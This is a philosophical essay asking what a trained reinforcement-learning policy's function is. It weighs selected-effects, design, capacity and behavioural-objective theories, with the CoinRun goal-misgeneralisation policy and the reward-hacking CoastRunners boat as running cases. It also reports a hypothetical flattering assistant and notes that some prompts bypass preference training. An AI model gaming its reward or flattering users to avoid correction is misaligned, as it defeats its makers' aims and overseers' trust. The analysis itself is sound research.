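Some things persist because of their effects without being for anything. In 1976 Christopher Boorse described a leaking gas hose. The gas poisons anyone who comes to repair the hose, so the leak stays. The leak is there because it poisons people, so on Wright's formula poisoning people is its function.

Wright conceded that his account had trouble with a similar case, in which a man grips an electrified pole and the current prevents him from letting go. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he responded by requiring that the effect be a "virtue", which in natural selection means an adaptive effect. This requirement is hard to apply to a policy. If a virtue is whatever raises reward, every disposition that reward strengthened has one, including the claw's. If it is whatever serves the designers, their intended aim is built into the definition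 of function.

Shea's list deals with the hose more simply, because neither natural selection nor learning preserved the leak. Similarly, suppose an assistant's flattery makes users less likely to report its mistakes, so its developers see no reason to retrain it. The flattery persists because it reduces complaints, but that is not its function, because no training signal strengthened it for that effect. Feedback confers a function only by changing or maintaining the network's dispositions, so a lack of correction is not enough.

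A list can be criticized for containing whichever cases its author wanted. Garson prefers a single definition, but has had difficulty finding one that excludes rocks. Hard rocks on a beach outlast soft ones because they are hard, yet biologists do not say that hardness is for resisting waves, or that a rock that crumbles has malfunctioned. Garson at first replied that selection takes place in populations, whose members affect one another's chances of lasting, whereas rocks on a beach erode independently. Critics then pointed to rocks that smash into each other as they roll down a mountain, or that grind together in a tumbler.

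In response, Garson has narrowed his notion of a population by requiring that its members affect one another by using common resources, as two hungry mice do when they run for the same food pellet. Rocks in a tumbler wear each other down but do not draw on a shared resource, so they are no longer a counterexample. But the requirement also means that a trained network has functions only if something in it competes or cooperates over a shared resource.

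### Duplicates with a different history

Suppose the matter in a swamp happens to form an exact replica of a living adult. Philosophers call this replica swampman. His heart pumps blood exactly as the original's does, but it has no ancestors, so on the selected-effects theory pumping blood is not its function. Similarly, suppose a random number generator happens to produce the parameters of the trained CoinRun network. The resulting network would go right on the same levels and miss the same coins, but on this theory its tendency to go right would have no function.

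Butlin accepts that swampman would not immediately be an agent. *Teleosemantics & Swampman* treats the matter as a choice between two senses of "optimised". A thing is optimised in the historical sense if some process optimised it, and in the structural sense if assuming that it is good at some task predicts its features well. Swampman is optimised only in the structural sense, but anyone who thinks that is enough for meaning must also accept that gas particles that briefly drift into the shape "1+1=2" have stated a truth. The essay also cites David Papineau's defence of the historical view, which is that an imaginary man is no objection to a theory about actual organisms, just as an imaginary liquid that behaves exactly like water is no objection to the theory that water is H₂O.

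If learning can create functions, Swampman would also soon have some. His brain would begin adjusting itself as soon as he looked around, and the accidental network could acquire functions once someone trained it. Cao describes a closely related proposal, on which a trait's function is what it is currently under selection pressure to do, and the environment determines the pressure. An accidental network would then have functions even sooner, from the moment training began. But a policy that has finished training seems to be under no such pressure, so the proposal would leave it without functions just when people start to rely on it. The historical version is therefore more useful for finished policies.

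Nobody will ever come across an accidental copy of a network with millions of parameters, but identical behaviour with a different history is common because developers often train one network to imitate another. Butlin discusses such a mimic. Suppose engineers record which move the CoinRun policy makes on each screen and train a second network by supervised learning to make the same moves. Even if the mimic behaves identically, Butlin holds that only the original has a goal, because the mimic's learning did not depend on where its moves led.

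The mimic's features would also differ in function from the original's. Training strengthened the mimic's tendency to go right because going right matched the recording. So when the mimic runs past a coin, as the original would have done, its tendency is performing its function, although the same moves are a failure in the original.

The difference between the two networks matters for repairing them, though an engineer deciding whether to use either one could fairly ignore it, since both will miss the coin. Further training with the coin in varied places would correct the original. The same training method would not correct the mimic unless someone changed the recorded answers, because the coin played no part in its training.

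The verdict on the mimic is less certain than the one on the accidental network. The recorded moves exist because they led to the coin, and Butlin grants that this helps to explain the mimic's behaviour, though only through the origin of its training data. On Millikan's version of the view, copies inherit the functions of their originals. A duplicate of the original network's parameter file would presumably inherit its functions. A new network that learned from the original's answers reproduces its behaviour but perhaps none of its internal workings, and the theory needs a more exact definition of copying to settle whether such a network inherits the functions too. The same uncertainty applies to language models, which are first trained to imitate human text.

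### Directed updates and missing competitors

Mutations occur regardless of whether they will help the organism. Gradient updates are different, because the algorithm calculates which changes will make rewarded actions more likely. If selection requires variation that is blind in the way mutation is, training may not be selection.

Garson's definition requires only that an activity caused the trait to be retained, and does not mention blind variation. A related requirement is that the activity must occur before it can be selected for. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of hearts, which natural selection cannot favour for pumping blood unless some hearts have already pumped it. Policy gradient training generally satisfies this requirement, because the policy chooses its moves partly by chance and the algorithm calculates the direction of each update only after receiving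 the resulting reward. Supervised learning fits less well, since a label can push a network towards an answer it has never given.

A more serious difference is that evolution selects among many competing organisms, whereas training usually adjusts a single network. Garson contrasts two processes in the brain to show why competition matters. If experimenters cover one of a kitten's eyes from birth, most neurons in its visual cortex come to respond only to the open eye. Covering both eyes does not have a similar effect, so disuse alone cannot explain the lost response to the covered eye. Connections from the open eye must be driving out the others, and Garson concludes that the surviving connections acquire a new function. Under Hebb's rule, a connection grows stronger when one neuron frequently activates another. No connection has to lose out to another for this to happen, and Garson holds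 that the rule by itself can only amplify functions that already exist. Gradient updates also strengthen connections, so they could be like Hebb's rule.

At the level of actions, they are not. The probabilities of all the actions in a situation add up to 1, so one action can become more likely only if others become less likely. Suppose each action has an adjustable score z(a), and the policy chooses actions with probability proportional to e raised to that score. The policy gradient rule then changes each score, on average, by

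Δz(a) = α · π(a) · (r(a) − r̄)

Here r(a) is the average reward that follows action a, and r̄ is the average over all actions, weighted by their probabilities. An action's score rises only if its reward is above the current average, so even a well-rewarded action's score falls if the average is higher. In the earlier example, an assistant is equally likely to agree with a user's mistaken claim or correct it, and agreeing earns a reward of 1 while correcting earns 0. The average reward is 0.5, so with α at 1 the score for agreeing rises by 0.25 on average and the score for correcting falls by 0.25.

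In the standard equation for competing types in a population, a type's share likewise grows in proportion to its current share and to the amount by which its fitness exceeds the average. Unlike organisms, however, actions in a policy are not replicators, meaning things that pass heritable variations on to copies. Fernando and colleagues (2012) reviewed theories that describe learning in the brain as Darwinian and found that most of the proposed mechanisms also involve selection without replicators. But Garson's definition requires only retention and a shared resource, and probability seems to qualify as the resource. The tendency to make one move rather than another can therefore have a function in his strict sense.

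The view is harder to apply to parts of the network. Suppose one set of connections produces a move to the right because the coin is there, and another produces a move to the right on every screen. Both produce the same move on the training levels, so a reward strengthens both, much as in Hebb's rule. Neither is strengthened at the other's expense, so on Garson's view neither acquires a new function in this way.

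Some competition may still occur. Once Brown and Young's policies could succeed by going for red objects, they learned little about the cross shape that also marked the reward. If one feature already secures most of the reward, another can add little, and the reward still to be gained could count as a shared resource. But this is a conjecture, because the experiment measured choices between objects rather than the strength of connections.

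An update that makes the policy go right on one screen also changes what it does on screens it has never seen, including those where the coin is behind the agent. Training never evaluated its behaviour on those screens. The same history of rewards therefore fits two descriptions of the policy. In the first, the policy has a single tendency to go right, which training kept because it led to coins, and running past a coin is a failure of that tendency. In the second, the policy has a narrower tendency to go right on screens like those in training, and its behaviour on other screens is a by-product with no function.

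## The views that function is an intended use or a present capacity

A policy's function can be understood as its intended use or as what it now contributes to a capacity of the larger system. On the first view, a delivery robot's policy is for delivering parcels, because that is why the engineers made it. On the second, a technician who repairs the robot might say the policy is for choosing routes, because that is what it contributes to the robot's ability to deliver parcels. Neither view requires us to work out which disposition the rewards strengthened, so we can apply either one without deciding whether the CoinRun policy has one broad tendency to go right or a narrower one.

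### Policies as artefacts

Philosophers usually define an artefact as something people intentionally make for a purpose by modifying materials. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Artifact*, software may qualify, while the shavings from woodcarving do not, because they are a by-product. A trained policy as a whole seems to qualify, since engineers choose the network, the reward and the levels, and train it because they want a policy that can play a game or drive. The CoinRun policy's habit of going right is more like the shavings, because it is a by-product of training that nobody wanted.

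On the intended-use view, if the makers of a policy want it to collect coins, then collecting coins is its function, and it fails whenever it runs past one. A network that learned to copy the policy's moves would have the same function if the network's makers also wanted it to collect coins, although the selected-effects theory treats the two differently.

In the simplest version of this view, an object has a function if someone designs, produces or uses it intending it to do a certain thing. Artiga's *A Dual-Aspect Theory of Artifact Function* sets out this version before criticising it. The view handles new inventions well. The first zip was for fastening two edges of cloth before any zip had done so, and a prototype that jammed would have had the same function. An amulet can be for warding off the evil eye although no amulet ever has. Accounts based on past success struggle with such cases.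 They would also struggle with a driving policy that has never completed a safe journey, which its engineers would still call a driving policy, though a bad one.

Intentions are not always necessary, though. A totem pole can have the function of strengthening a group's identity even if nobody in the group has that in mind. Intentions also don't seem sufficient, since a person can intend even an untrained network with random parameters to cure diseases. In *Artifacts and Their Functions*, Eaton rejects makers' intentions as the source of function and applies Millikan's historical theory to artefacts instead. But on Millikan's theory, intentions have functions of their own, so a tool can get a derived function from its maker's intention.

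In *Produced to Use*, Houkes and Vermaas (2009) still base function on intentions but limit which ones count. They start from the use plan, a series of actions people take with an object to reach a goal, such as filling a coffee machine with water and grounds to make coffee. To justifiably ascribe a function to an object, a person must believe that the object can perform that function and that the plan works partly because it can. The person must be able to justify both beliefs, and must either have passed the plan on to others or have received it from its designer. Someone who merely hopes that a random network will cure diseases does not meet these conditions.

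Use plans also explain how someone can use a thing wrongly. Proper use follows a plan that a community has established, usually because recognised designers devised it. As *Knowledge of artefact functions* points out, users learn what a thing is for mainly from what its designers tell them rather than from its physical characteristics. This is especially true of a policy, because no buyer can tell from its millions of parameters whether it is meant for warehouses or public roads.

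### The boat that never finished

OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) describes a policy that the company trained to play CoastRunners, a boat-racing computer game. Most people take the aim of the game to be finishing quickly, preferably ahead of the other boats, but the game gives points only for hitting targets along the route. The policy learned to turn in a large circle in a lagoon, timing its movement to hit three targets each time they reappeared. Its boat repeatedly caught fire, crashed into other boats and went the wrong way, but the policy's average score was 20% higher than that of human players.

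The policy fails if its function is to do what its makers wanted, which was to race the boat, but succeeds better than most people would if its function is to obtain its reward. The selected-effects theory also counts the circling as a success, since training strengthened this behavior because it hit targets.

The researchers chose the score as the reward, so they also intended the policy to collect points, but only as a means to racing well. They had assumed that the score would reflect how well a player raced. DeepMind (2020) similarly describes the points as a shaping reward, which is extra reward for steps on the way to the real goal. Someone who wants a thing only as a means does not get what they wanted if they get the means without the end. A dog trainer gives treats so that the dog will learn to sit, but eating treats is not the dog's function. Similarly, the reward's function can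 be to shape the policy while the policy's function is to race.

The design view also identifies what went wrong, which is that the means was badly made. DeepMind notes that shaping rewards can change which policy is best unless they are "potential-based". To make them so, the designers give each situation s a number Φ(s), which might rise as the boat nears the finish, and pay a bonus for moving from s to s′ of

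γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

With γ at 1, a move from a position worth 3 to one worth 5 earns 2 points, and the move back loses 2. The bonuses around any closed loop add up to zero, so circling earns nothing overall. The targets in CoastRunners added points on every lap and never subtracted any.

The answer is less simple on Houkes and Vermaas's theory, because it depends on what people can justifiably believe. Before anyone watched the trained boat, its makers may have had good reason to think that it could finish a race. After watching it circle, they had none, so they could no longer justifiably ascribe that function to it. The theory therefore no longer seems to imply that the boat failed. Houkes and Vermaas would attribute the failure to the use plan, because designers can make mistakes and using a thing as they recommend is not always an effective way to reach the goal.

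Artiga's own theory helps to explain why the boat is hard to classify. In a paradigm case of artefact function, someone who controls an object intends it to have an effect, and people have reproduced objects of that type partly because they had that effect. Hammers meet both conditions for driving nails. The boat's makers intended it to finish races, but training kept its circling because circling hit targets. Finishing races meets only the condition about intention, even if strengthening in training counts as a kind of reproduction. If it does count, hitting targets meets the condition about reproduction, but the makers intended it only as a means.

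### Makers who disagree and users who repurpose

The boat's makers had more than one aim. They included the game in a benchmark to measure how well learning systems do at racing games. Someone who wanted to know only how well an algorithm can maximise a given score would count scoring 20% above human players as an excellent result. *An Aristotelian Ontology of Instrumental Goals* (Fourie, 2025) treats AI systems as complex artefacts on which people impose ends through design, training and deployment. These ends include maximising reward, serving users and accomplishing tasks, and they can conflict. Appealing to what people intended therefore does not rule out reward as a policy's function until we say whose intention counts and for what.

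Some of a maker's intentions are irrelevant to an artifact's function. Houkes and Vermaas consider mobile phones that a company produced to enlarge its market share. That intention does not put the phones in the same category as cars and laptops that other companies produced for the same reason. On their theory, enlarging market share is not a function of the phone because it plays no part in the plan for using one. Similarly, if a company trains a policy to please investors, pleasing investors is not the policy's function, because customers do not use it for that.

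Other cases are harder. Langosco and colleagues trained their CoinRun policy to study how policies go wrong. A run past the coin is a useful result relative to that plan but a failure relative to the plan of winning the game. The theory allows both verdicts and does not determine which is correct until someone specifies the plan.

Users can add plans that no maker had in mind. People once took aspirin only as a painkiller, but many now take a low daily dose to prevent blood clots. A retired airliner can become a museum piece. Similarly, the boat is now used as an example in talks on reward hacking, and Laidlaw (2025) remarks in *A New Definition & Improved Mitigation for Reward Hacking* that such a talk has to start with it. The boat serves this purpose only because it circles instead of finishing the race.

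People disagree about whether a new use gives even a simple tool a new function. In *Dialogue on What It Means For Something to Have A Function/Purpose*, Ramana, Steve and John discuss a hammer whose owner starts to use it only as a doorstop. Steve thinks most philosophers would see no deep fact about whether it is still for pounding nails, because a hammer's purpose derives from people's intentions. Ramana would say that the hammer had the doorstop function all along, and wants to know what about an arrangement of matter gives it a function.

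Suppose a game designer uses the CoinRun policy to check that new levels are passable. It suits the job because it dodges obstacles, heads for the far end and does not stop for coins. On the intentional view, it acquires the function of testing levels when the designer adopts this plan. On Ramana's view, it already had that function when training ended. Ramana's view makes a policy's function independent of what anyone wants, but it also gives the policy a function for every purpose the policy could usefully serve.

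### What a part contributes to the whole

The pointer of a sundial is there because someone wanted it to cast a shadow on the dial. Cummins (1975), in *Functional Analysis*, accepts this as an explanation because it gives the reason someone put the pointer there. But nobody put the circling into the boat's policy. The researchers wanted a boat that races, which explains why the policy exists and why people call its behaviour a failure, but not how the boat scores.

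Cummins argues that explanations of this last kind are where science mainly needs the idea of function. On an assembly line, each worker or machine has a task, and the line can make its product because each can do its task and the tasks follow one another in the right order. A worker can do many other things, but the worker's function on the line is whatever we cite to explain what the line can do. In general, a part x has the function of doing F in a system s, relative to an analysis of the system's capacity to do G, if

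1. x can do F in s, and
2. the analysis adequately explains how s can do G partly by citing x's capacity to do F.

The heart's capacity to pump helps to explain how the circulatory system transports food, oxygen and wastes, so pumping is its function relative to that explanation. Function in this sense doesn't depend on past selection or present benefit. Cummins says that pigeons' wings would still have the function of enabling them to fly even if flying no longer helped pigeons to maintain their species. By the same reasoning, whatever part of the CoinRun network times the jumps has the function of clearing obstacles, even in a level without a coin.

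This account allows "obstacle avoidance" or "navigation" as a function, but only for something inside a larger system. Cummins points out that we speak of an organism's function only in relation to something that contains it, such as a hive or an ecosystem. Anyone who says a policy's function is navigation therefore has to name the containing system. In a delivery robot, the policy chooses the route, which helps to explain how the robot delivers parcels. During training, the same policy produces the moves from which the algorithm learns, so its function relative to the training system is to supply experience. The two functions are compatible because they help to explain different capacities.

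Critics think this attributes functions too freely. Artiga notes that any contribution to a capacity of a larger system might count as a function. Cummins anticipates the problem with a deliberately silly example. Every part of the circulatory system makes a sound, and the heartbeat makes the combined noise throb. The heart's beating therefore helps explain the system's capacity to make a throbbing noise, which suggests that throbbing is one of the heart's functions.

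Cummins replies that some analyses explain more than others. An analysis is more interesting to the extent that the parts' capacities are simpler than the whole's, differ from it in kind, and are connected by a complex organisation. Explaining a large noise by smaller noises does badly on all three counts, so there is little point in talking about functions there. He admits that this is a matter of degree.

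The reply rules out some empty claims about policies, such as the claim that a policy goes right because it contains a part for going right, but it does not rule out the boat's circling. Arriving at three targets just as they reappear is a sophisticated ability made up of simpler ones, and an analysis of it could be as interesting as an analysis of racing. Cummins's test measures how much an analysis explains, and bad behaviour can need as much explanation as good behaviour.

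The account also has trouble with malfunction. Under Cummins's definition, a part that cannot do something does not have the function of doing it, so a heart too damaged to pump is not malfunctioning when it fails to pump. Likewise, if no part of the CoinRun network can steer towards a coin in the middle of a level, no part has the function of doing so, and missing the coin is not a malfunction. This is a serious problem for anyone who wants function to distinguish success from failure.

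*Dispositionalism and Dysfunction* rejects the usual argument that accounts of function as a present capacity have no place for dysfunction, and gives claims of dysfunction their own role in explaining how a system works. *Functional Analysis and Etiology* shares Cummins's aim of explaining present capacities but suggests adding a historical constraint. Neander (2017), in *Functional analysis and the species design*, argues that explanations of how bodies and brains operate already use a notion of normal, proper function different from the one Cummins defined.

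A standard of normality would be useful for policies in some cases. If a memory fault corrupts one robot's copy of a policy, a technician can compare it with the copies in other robots to find out what it should be doing. But a flaw in the original parameter file will be in every copy, so the comparison will not reveal it. Retraining the policy does not supply a norm either, since policies that differ only in their random seed can prefer different objects.

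Millikan (2021) thinks historical functions and Cummins's functions are both useful to biology, and that it is pointless to argue over which analysis is correct. The philosopher Beth Preston accepts both kinds for artefacts. Artiga objects that a hammer would then have two functions with the same content, driving nails. That duplication is harmless for a hammer, but in the CoinRun policy the two functions differ. The habit of going right has the historical function of reaching the coin, but it contributes to the policy's present abilities by taking the character to the end of the level. Anyone who accepts both notions still has to say which one they are using when they make a claim about the policy's function.

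### Capabilities and trying

People who say that a policy is for navigation may mean only that it can navigate. Harding and Sharadin, in *What is it for a Machine Learning Model to Have a Capability?*, analyse claims about what a model can do, with language models as their main example. They propose a conditional analysis, on which a model has a capability when it would reliably succeed if it tried.

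The reliability requirement excludes success by luck. A program that picks words at random has some chance of producing any correct answer, but it is able to do almost nothing. A single failure does not prove inability either, just as an expert on vases does not lose the skill in a badly lit room. Harding and Sharadin therefore require only that, under some conditions, such as a suitable phrasing of the task, the model reliably succeeds whenever it tries.

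The reference to trying is needed because a model can reliably produce the right result while doing something else. BERT, an early language model, scored well on tests of whether one statement follows from others. Much of its success came from simple rules of thumb, such as accepting any conclusion that shared enough words with the premises, and it did much worse on examples designed to make those rules fail. The CoinRun policy's training record is flawed evidence that it can reach coins for the same reason.

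For Harding and Sharadin, a model tries to do something if the best explanation of its output is that the output was directed at doing that thing. Trying in this sense requires no will or feeling of effort. In their behavioural test, the output should change when the part of the input that matters to the task changes, and stay the same when only irrelevant details change. If a model is adding 23 and 34, its answer should change when 23 becomes 24 and stay the same when the user writes "plus" instead of the symbol. A model instructed to answer 57 to everything would give the right sum but fail the test. A model can also pass the test and get the sum wrong, so trying does not guarantee success.

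Harding and Sharadin leave models trained from scratch by reinforcement learning to future work, but the coin experiments suggest how their test might apply. The policy mostly takes the same course wherever the coin is, although the coin's position matters to the task of reaching it, so the policy does not count as trying to reach the coin. The position of an obstacle also matters to getting past it, and the policy gets through levels it has never seen, so it must adjust its jumps to the obstacles. It therefore counts as trying to get past them, and because it usually succeeds, it has the capability to do so.

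Researchers would have to change the test to compare whole routes rather than single actions, because a game policy chooses from only a few actions and different situations often call for the same one. For example, if the coin moves from the end of the level to the middle while the character is still at the start, even a policy that seeks coins will keep moving right at first.

A policy that never tries to reach the coin is also a problem for the analysis, because there are no attempts by which to judge it. Harding and Sharadin discuss an imaginary language model trained so well that no prompt can get it to try to produce hate speech. Perhaps it would still succeed if it tried, yet it seems natural to say that training has removed the ability. They suggest a possible amendment, under which there must be something that the model is likely enough to do in practice and that would result in success.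 Like Shah and colleagues, they accept success after a little further training as evidence that a model already had an ability.

They also distinguish general abilities from abilities in a particular setting. A person who has memorised every vase that an auction house handles can detect forgeries there, but may not be able to elsewhere. The CoinRun policy has the ability to reach the coin in the setting where the coin is always at the end of the level, but it does not follow that it can reach coins in general.

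### Why a capability is not yet a function

The clearest examples of capabilities that are not functions come from real language models. Training on human preferences makes models much less likely to produce hate speech, but Harding and Sharadin give reasons to think it leaves the ability intact: it changes the parameters relatively little, a small amount of further training can undo it, and some prompts bypass it. The training mainly changes how often the model tries. If they are right, producing hate speech is still one of the model's capabilities, although its developers do not want it and the training worked against it.

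Cummins makes the same distinction when he says that a thing may be capable of pumping even though pumping is not its function. A claim about capability is about what would happen if the policy tried, so it implies nothing about whether the policy should try. While the boat circles in the lagoon, it is not trying to finish the race, so its circling does not show that it would fail if it tried. But if its function is to finish races, it is failing on every lap. Saying that the boat's function is to steer would not help either. The boat steers skilfully in the lagoon and would have to steer skilfully in a race, so steering cannot explain why circling is a failure and finishing is a success.

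Houkes and Vermaas count a capability as a function when a use plan works partly because the object has that capability. Cummins counts it as a function when it has a role in an analysis of how a larger system does something. Neither view requires the capability to be narrow, so navigation can be a function. Suppose engineers train a policy to reach whatever address it receives, on many different maps, and sell it for use in many kinds of robot. Its makers intend it to navigate, and each robot depends on it to do so. If an owner types in the wrong address and the robot arrives there, the policy has still performed its function.

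Nobody gave the CoinRun policy a destination. It can still acquire the function of crossing levels if a game designer uses it to test them, but that function comes from the designer's plan and not from the policy's skill alone.

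## The view that function is the objective that best explains behaviour

On a fourth view, a policy's function is the objective that best predicts its behaviour, or that allows the shortest description of it. We can look for that objective without knowing the policy's reward, its history or anyone's intentions. For example, someone who had only watched the CoinRun policy could predict that it will get past whatever is in its way and keep going right, and on this view that is enough to identify what the policy is for.

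### Predicting by purpose

The view has its roots in the work of the philosopher Daniel Dennett, who distinguishes three ways to predict what a thing will do in *True Believers* (1981). From the physical stance, we apply the laws of physics to its composition. From the design stance, we assume that it works as designed, which is how almost anyone can tell when an alarm clock will ring without knowing what is inside. From the intentional stance, we treat it as a rational agent. We work out what it ought to believe and want in its situation, and predict that it will act to get what it wants. In a typical chess position, for example, a player has many legal moves but perhaps only half a dozen worth considering, so assuming that the player wants to win rules out most moves.

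For Dennett, any system that we can reliably predict in this way really does have beliefs and desires, because there is nothing more to having them. This seems too broad, because we could say that a lectern believes it is at the centre of the civilised world and wants to stay there, and correctly predict that it will. Dennett replies that we already knew the lectern would not move, so the interpretation gives us no new power to predict. In contrast, saying that the CoinRun policy wants to go right lets us predict its route through levels it has never played, which nobody could work out by reading its parameters.

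Dennett argues that even an observer who could predict behaviour without the intentional stance would miss something real by not using it. He imagines Martians who can predict Wall Street by calculating the movements of its particles. If they did not see the brokers as agents, they would miss that a broker can order 500 shares of General Motors with any of countless finger movements and sounds, with much the same effect on the market. Likewise, a complete list of the CoinRun policy's moves would not show that very different sequences all take the character to the right. How well the intentional stance works is an objective fact, even though we are free to adopt it or not.

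However, two interpretations may work equally well, and Dennett thinks there is then no fact about which is correct. Dennett (1988), in *Evolution, Error and Intentionality*, extends this to functions. He describes a vending machine built to accept US quarters that ends up in Panama, where some quarter-balboa coins have the same weight, size and metal. If a local drinks company chose the machine because it accepts these coins, accepting them is now its function and accepting a US quarter is a mistake, even though nothing inside the machine has changed. He also says that when the evidence supports more than one account of an organ's function, no deeper fact makes one of them right.

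Dennett argues that we make more reliable claims about function by looking at what a thing does well than by looking at how it came about. Someone may set out to make a pocket watch, for example, and produce a useless watch that is a superb paperweight. Ignoring history altogether takes this advice further than he does. In his drinks company example, the company's choice matters, and he thinks we can only make sense of biological functions by considering what natural selection favoured.

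### Purpose as a shorter description

Ramana and colleagues discuss a way to make "best explains" more exact. Suppose we describe an object by writing a program that outputs a full specification of it. Sometimes the shortest program has the form

find the x that maximises objective(x), subject to constraints(x)

John proposes that we can model an object well as the product of optimisation for an objective if a program that describes the object by optimising for that objective is much shorter than any program of another form. He applies this to a pile of driftwood whose pieces fit together into a sphere with almost no gaps. A program that looks for pieces with the smallest gaps between them can describe the pile in far fewer bits than one that lists every shape. As someone scatters the pieces along the beach, the saving shrinks and the pile gradually loses its function. The pile has the same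 function whether a collector or the tide put it there, so swampman's heart would have the function of pumping blood even though it formed by chance.

Steve objects that the shortest description of anything is plausibly the initial state of the universe plus the laws of physics. Physicists can even express much of physics as an optimisation, using a "principle of least action". John answers that we should measure how much an objective shortens a description relative to what we already know. Given the laws of physics, adding an objective shortens the description of the driftwood but not that of a rock.

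This makes function depend partly on the observer's knowledge. Someone who has the concept of a coin can state the objective "reach the coin" briefly, while someone without it would have to describe the coin's appearance in detail. Ramana welcomes this dependence. Once we fix what an observer knows, there is a fact about which objectives shorten the description of the behaviour, and the observer can be wrong about it.

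John's example of a trained system is a neural network that plays Go. Instead of sending someone all its parameters, we could send the layout of the network, the quantity that training minimised, and whatever random detail is left over. For the CoinRun network, this method gives two answers, depending on what we compress. A short description of its parameters would include the training and its reward for coins, while a short description of its behaviour on levels with the coin elsewhere would include moving right. An account of function that doesn't rely on training history therefore has to compress the behaviour.

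*Adaptation Executors and the Telos Margin*, an online essay, does this. It defines a system's "telos" as the number of bits we save by describing its behaviour through a goal:

telos = (behaviour complexity + C) − utility complexity

Behaviour complexity is the length of the shortest program that computes the system's next action from everything it has observed and done so far. Utility complexity is the length of a utility function (a rule that scores possible histories) for which the behaviour is optimal, plus the number of bits needed to pick out this behaviour from the others that are optimal for the same function. We choose the function that makes this total smallest.

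Both the second part and the constant C deal with goals that fit too easily. Any behaviour is optimal for a utility function that rewards exactly that behaviour, but writing the function means writing out the whole behaviour, plus a fixed overhead, C. A function that scores everything zero is very short, but every behaviour is optimal for it, so identifying the right one takes nearly as many bits as describing it directly. Suppose a policy's behaviour takes 10,000 bits to describe. If a 200-bit utility function narrows the possibilities enough that 1,800 more bits identify the behaviour, the telos is 8,000 bits plus C.

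The essay gives an imaginary paperclip-maximising AI as an example of very high telos, because its goal is simple but its responses to obstacles are complicated. A pocket calculator has almost no telos, because its only plausible goal is to give the right answers, and describing that goal takes as long as describing what the calculator does. Humans fall somewhere between the two.

Nobody can compute the telos of a real policy exactly, because no general procedure finds the shortest program for a task. The definition also requires the behaviour to be optimal. The CoinRun policy sometimes dies on its way to the right, so a utility function for which it is optimal would have to reward its mistakes too. John anticipates this difficulty, noting that real products of optimisation are usually not fully optimised.

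### Agents and devices

Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018), in *Agents and Devices*, allow for mistakes by using probabilities. They start from a trajectory τ, the record of what a system observed and did, and compare two kinds of explanation. A device follows a rule that links what it observes directly to what it does. An agent acts to obtain some reward. We don't know which rule or which reward function is involved, so we average over all the candidates:

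p_dev(τ) = Σ η(d) · p(τ | d), summed over devices d

p_agt(τ) = Σ η(R) · p(τ | R), summed over reward functions R

The prior η is how plausible each candidate was before we saw the trajectory, and p(τ | R) is the probability that an agent pursuing R would produce it. Orseau and colleagues assume that at each step an agent takes one of the best actions for R with probability 1 − ε and some other action with probability ε. They then average over all values of ε, so a few bad moves do not rule R out. If agents and devices are equally likely at the start, Bayes' rule gives

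P(agent | τ) = p_agt(τ) / (p_agt(τ) + p_dev(τ))

Bayes' rule also shows which reward function the agent is probably pursuing:

η(R | τ) ∝ p(τ | R) · η(R)

Orseau and colleagues tried this on a triangle that moves around a small grid containing four balloons, each a possible goal. They scored each explanation by −ln p(τ), so lower is better. When the triangle ran in circles for 25 steps, the device explanation scored 18.0 and the agent explanation 37.5. When it went straight to the magenta balloon, the device explanation scored 18.2 and the agent explanation 11.3. The agent explanation also scored better when the triangle took 66 steps to reach the blue balloon, a trip that could have taken 36.

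A system can count as an "agent" here without planning internally. Orseau and colleagues mention the policy network of AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program, which can play well by reacting to each position without searching ahead. We could describe the network as a device by listing its parameters, but "it wants to win at Go" is a far simpler description.

Langosco and colleagues use this comparison as the formal test in their definition of goal misgeneralisation. A policy passes if p_agt(τ) is greater than p_dev(τ) on average, and the reward function it then appears to optimise is its behavioural objective. To check the definition, they scripted trajectories in a 20 × 20 grid to imitate policies that fail in different ways. One script took the shortest path to the square where the goal had been during training, although the goal had moved. Another imitated a policy that had memorised one route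 but had to start somewhere else, so it wandered at random unless it crossed the route.

For the script that went to the old square, the agent explanation scored 14.1 and the device explanation 30, so the trajectory is e^15.9, or about 8 million, times as probable under the agent explanation as under the device explanation. For the script that wandered, the scores were 72 and 69. The trajectory is only e^−3, or about 0.05, times as probable under the agent explanation, which makes the probability of an agent about 5%. The published figure is 6.7%, and rounding in the two scores could account for the difference. The method therefore distinguishes a policy that competently goes to the wrong place from one that wanders.

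### What the priors contribute

The assumption that agents and devices are equally likely hardly matters for the first script. Someone who initially put the odds at a thousand to one against an agent would still end up at about 8,000 to one in favour. It does matter for the second script, where someone who started out 95% sure of an agent would end up at roughly even odds.

The choice of candidates matters more, because the method can only find an objective that someone has included. In the triangle experiment, the only possible goals were the four balloons. One trajectory followed the walls, and the device explanation won easily, but "stay near walls" was not on the list of goals. The CoastRunners boat that circles in its lagoon might also look like a device to someone who considered only goals such as finishing the race. It would probably look like an agent if the list included "hit targets".

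When several candidates are on the list, the prior also helps to choose between them. For two reward functions,

η(R₁ | τ) / η(R₂ | τ) = [p(τ | R₁) / p(τ | R₂)] · [η(R₁) / η(R₂)]

On the CoinRun training levels, "go right" and "reach the coin" predict almost the same moves. The likelihood ratio is therefore close to 1, and the odds between the two objectives stay close to our prior odds however many of these levels we watch.

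Langosco and colleagues gave every accessible square in their grid the same prior. Orseau and colleagues also consider a prior of 2^−ℓ for an objective whose description is ℓ bits long, so each extra bit halves its prior probability. With this prior, the most probable objective is the one with the shortest total description, counting the bits for the objective and the bits for the moves it fails to predict. This makes the Bayesian method nearly equivalent to the compression proposal.

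However, a sufficiently powerful programming language can describe any agent as a device by including a general program for pursuing goals. Describing something as a device then adds at most the length of that program to the description. Orseau and colleagues consider penalising slow programs as well as long ones, but this could make everything look like an agent, because the penalty would not count the computation their agents need to find the best action. To offset this, they suggest a prior of 2^−2ℓ for goals. The adjustment is reasonable, but it shows that we must already have some idea of what should count as an agent to use the method. Langosco and colleagues also concede that it is generally hard to define a useful prior over objectives, and that the calculation soon becomes impossible in large environments.

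### Why the CoinRun policy is for going right

Nobody has computed these probabilities for the trained CoinRun network, but a simplified calculation shows how they would change the odds. Suppose a policy seeking the coin would turn towards a coin in the middle of a level 90% of the time, while one that goes right would carry on past it 90% of the time. Each time the policy passes a coin, the odds shift by a factor of 9 towards going right. Even someone who began at 99 to 1 in favour of the coin would favour going right by about 7 to 1 after three such levels.

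On this view, the policy's function is to go right, so it succeeds even when it runs past a coin. If its training history or its makers' wishes determined its function, that function would be to get the coin, and running past it would be a failure. An accidental copy of the network, or a second network that had learned to imitate its moves, would have the same function because it would behave the same way.

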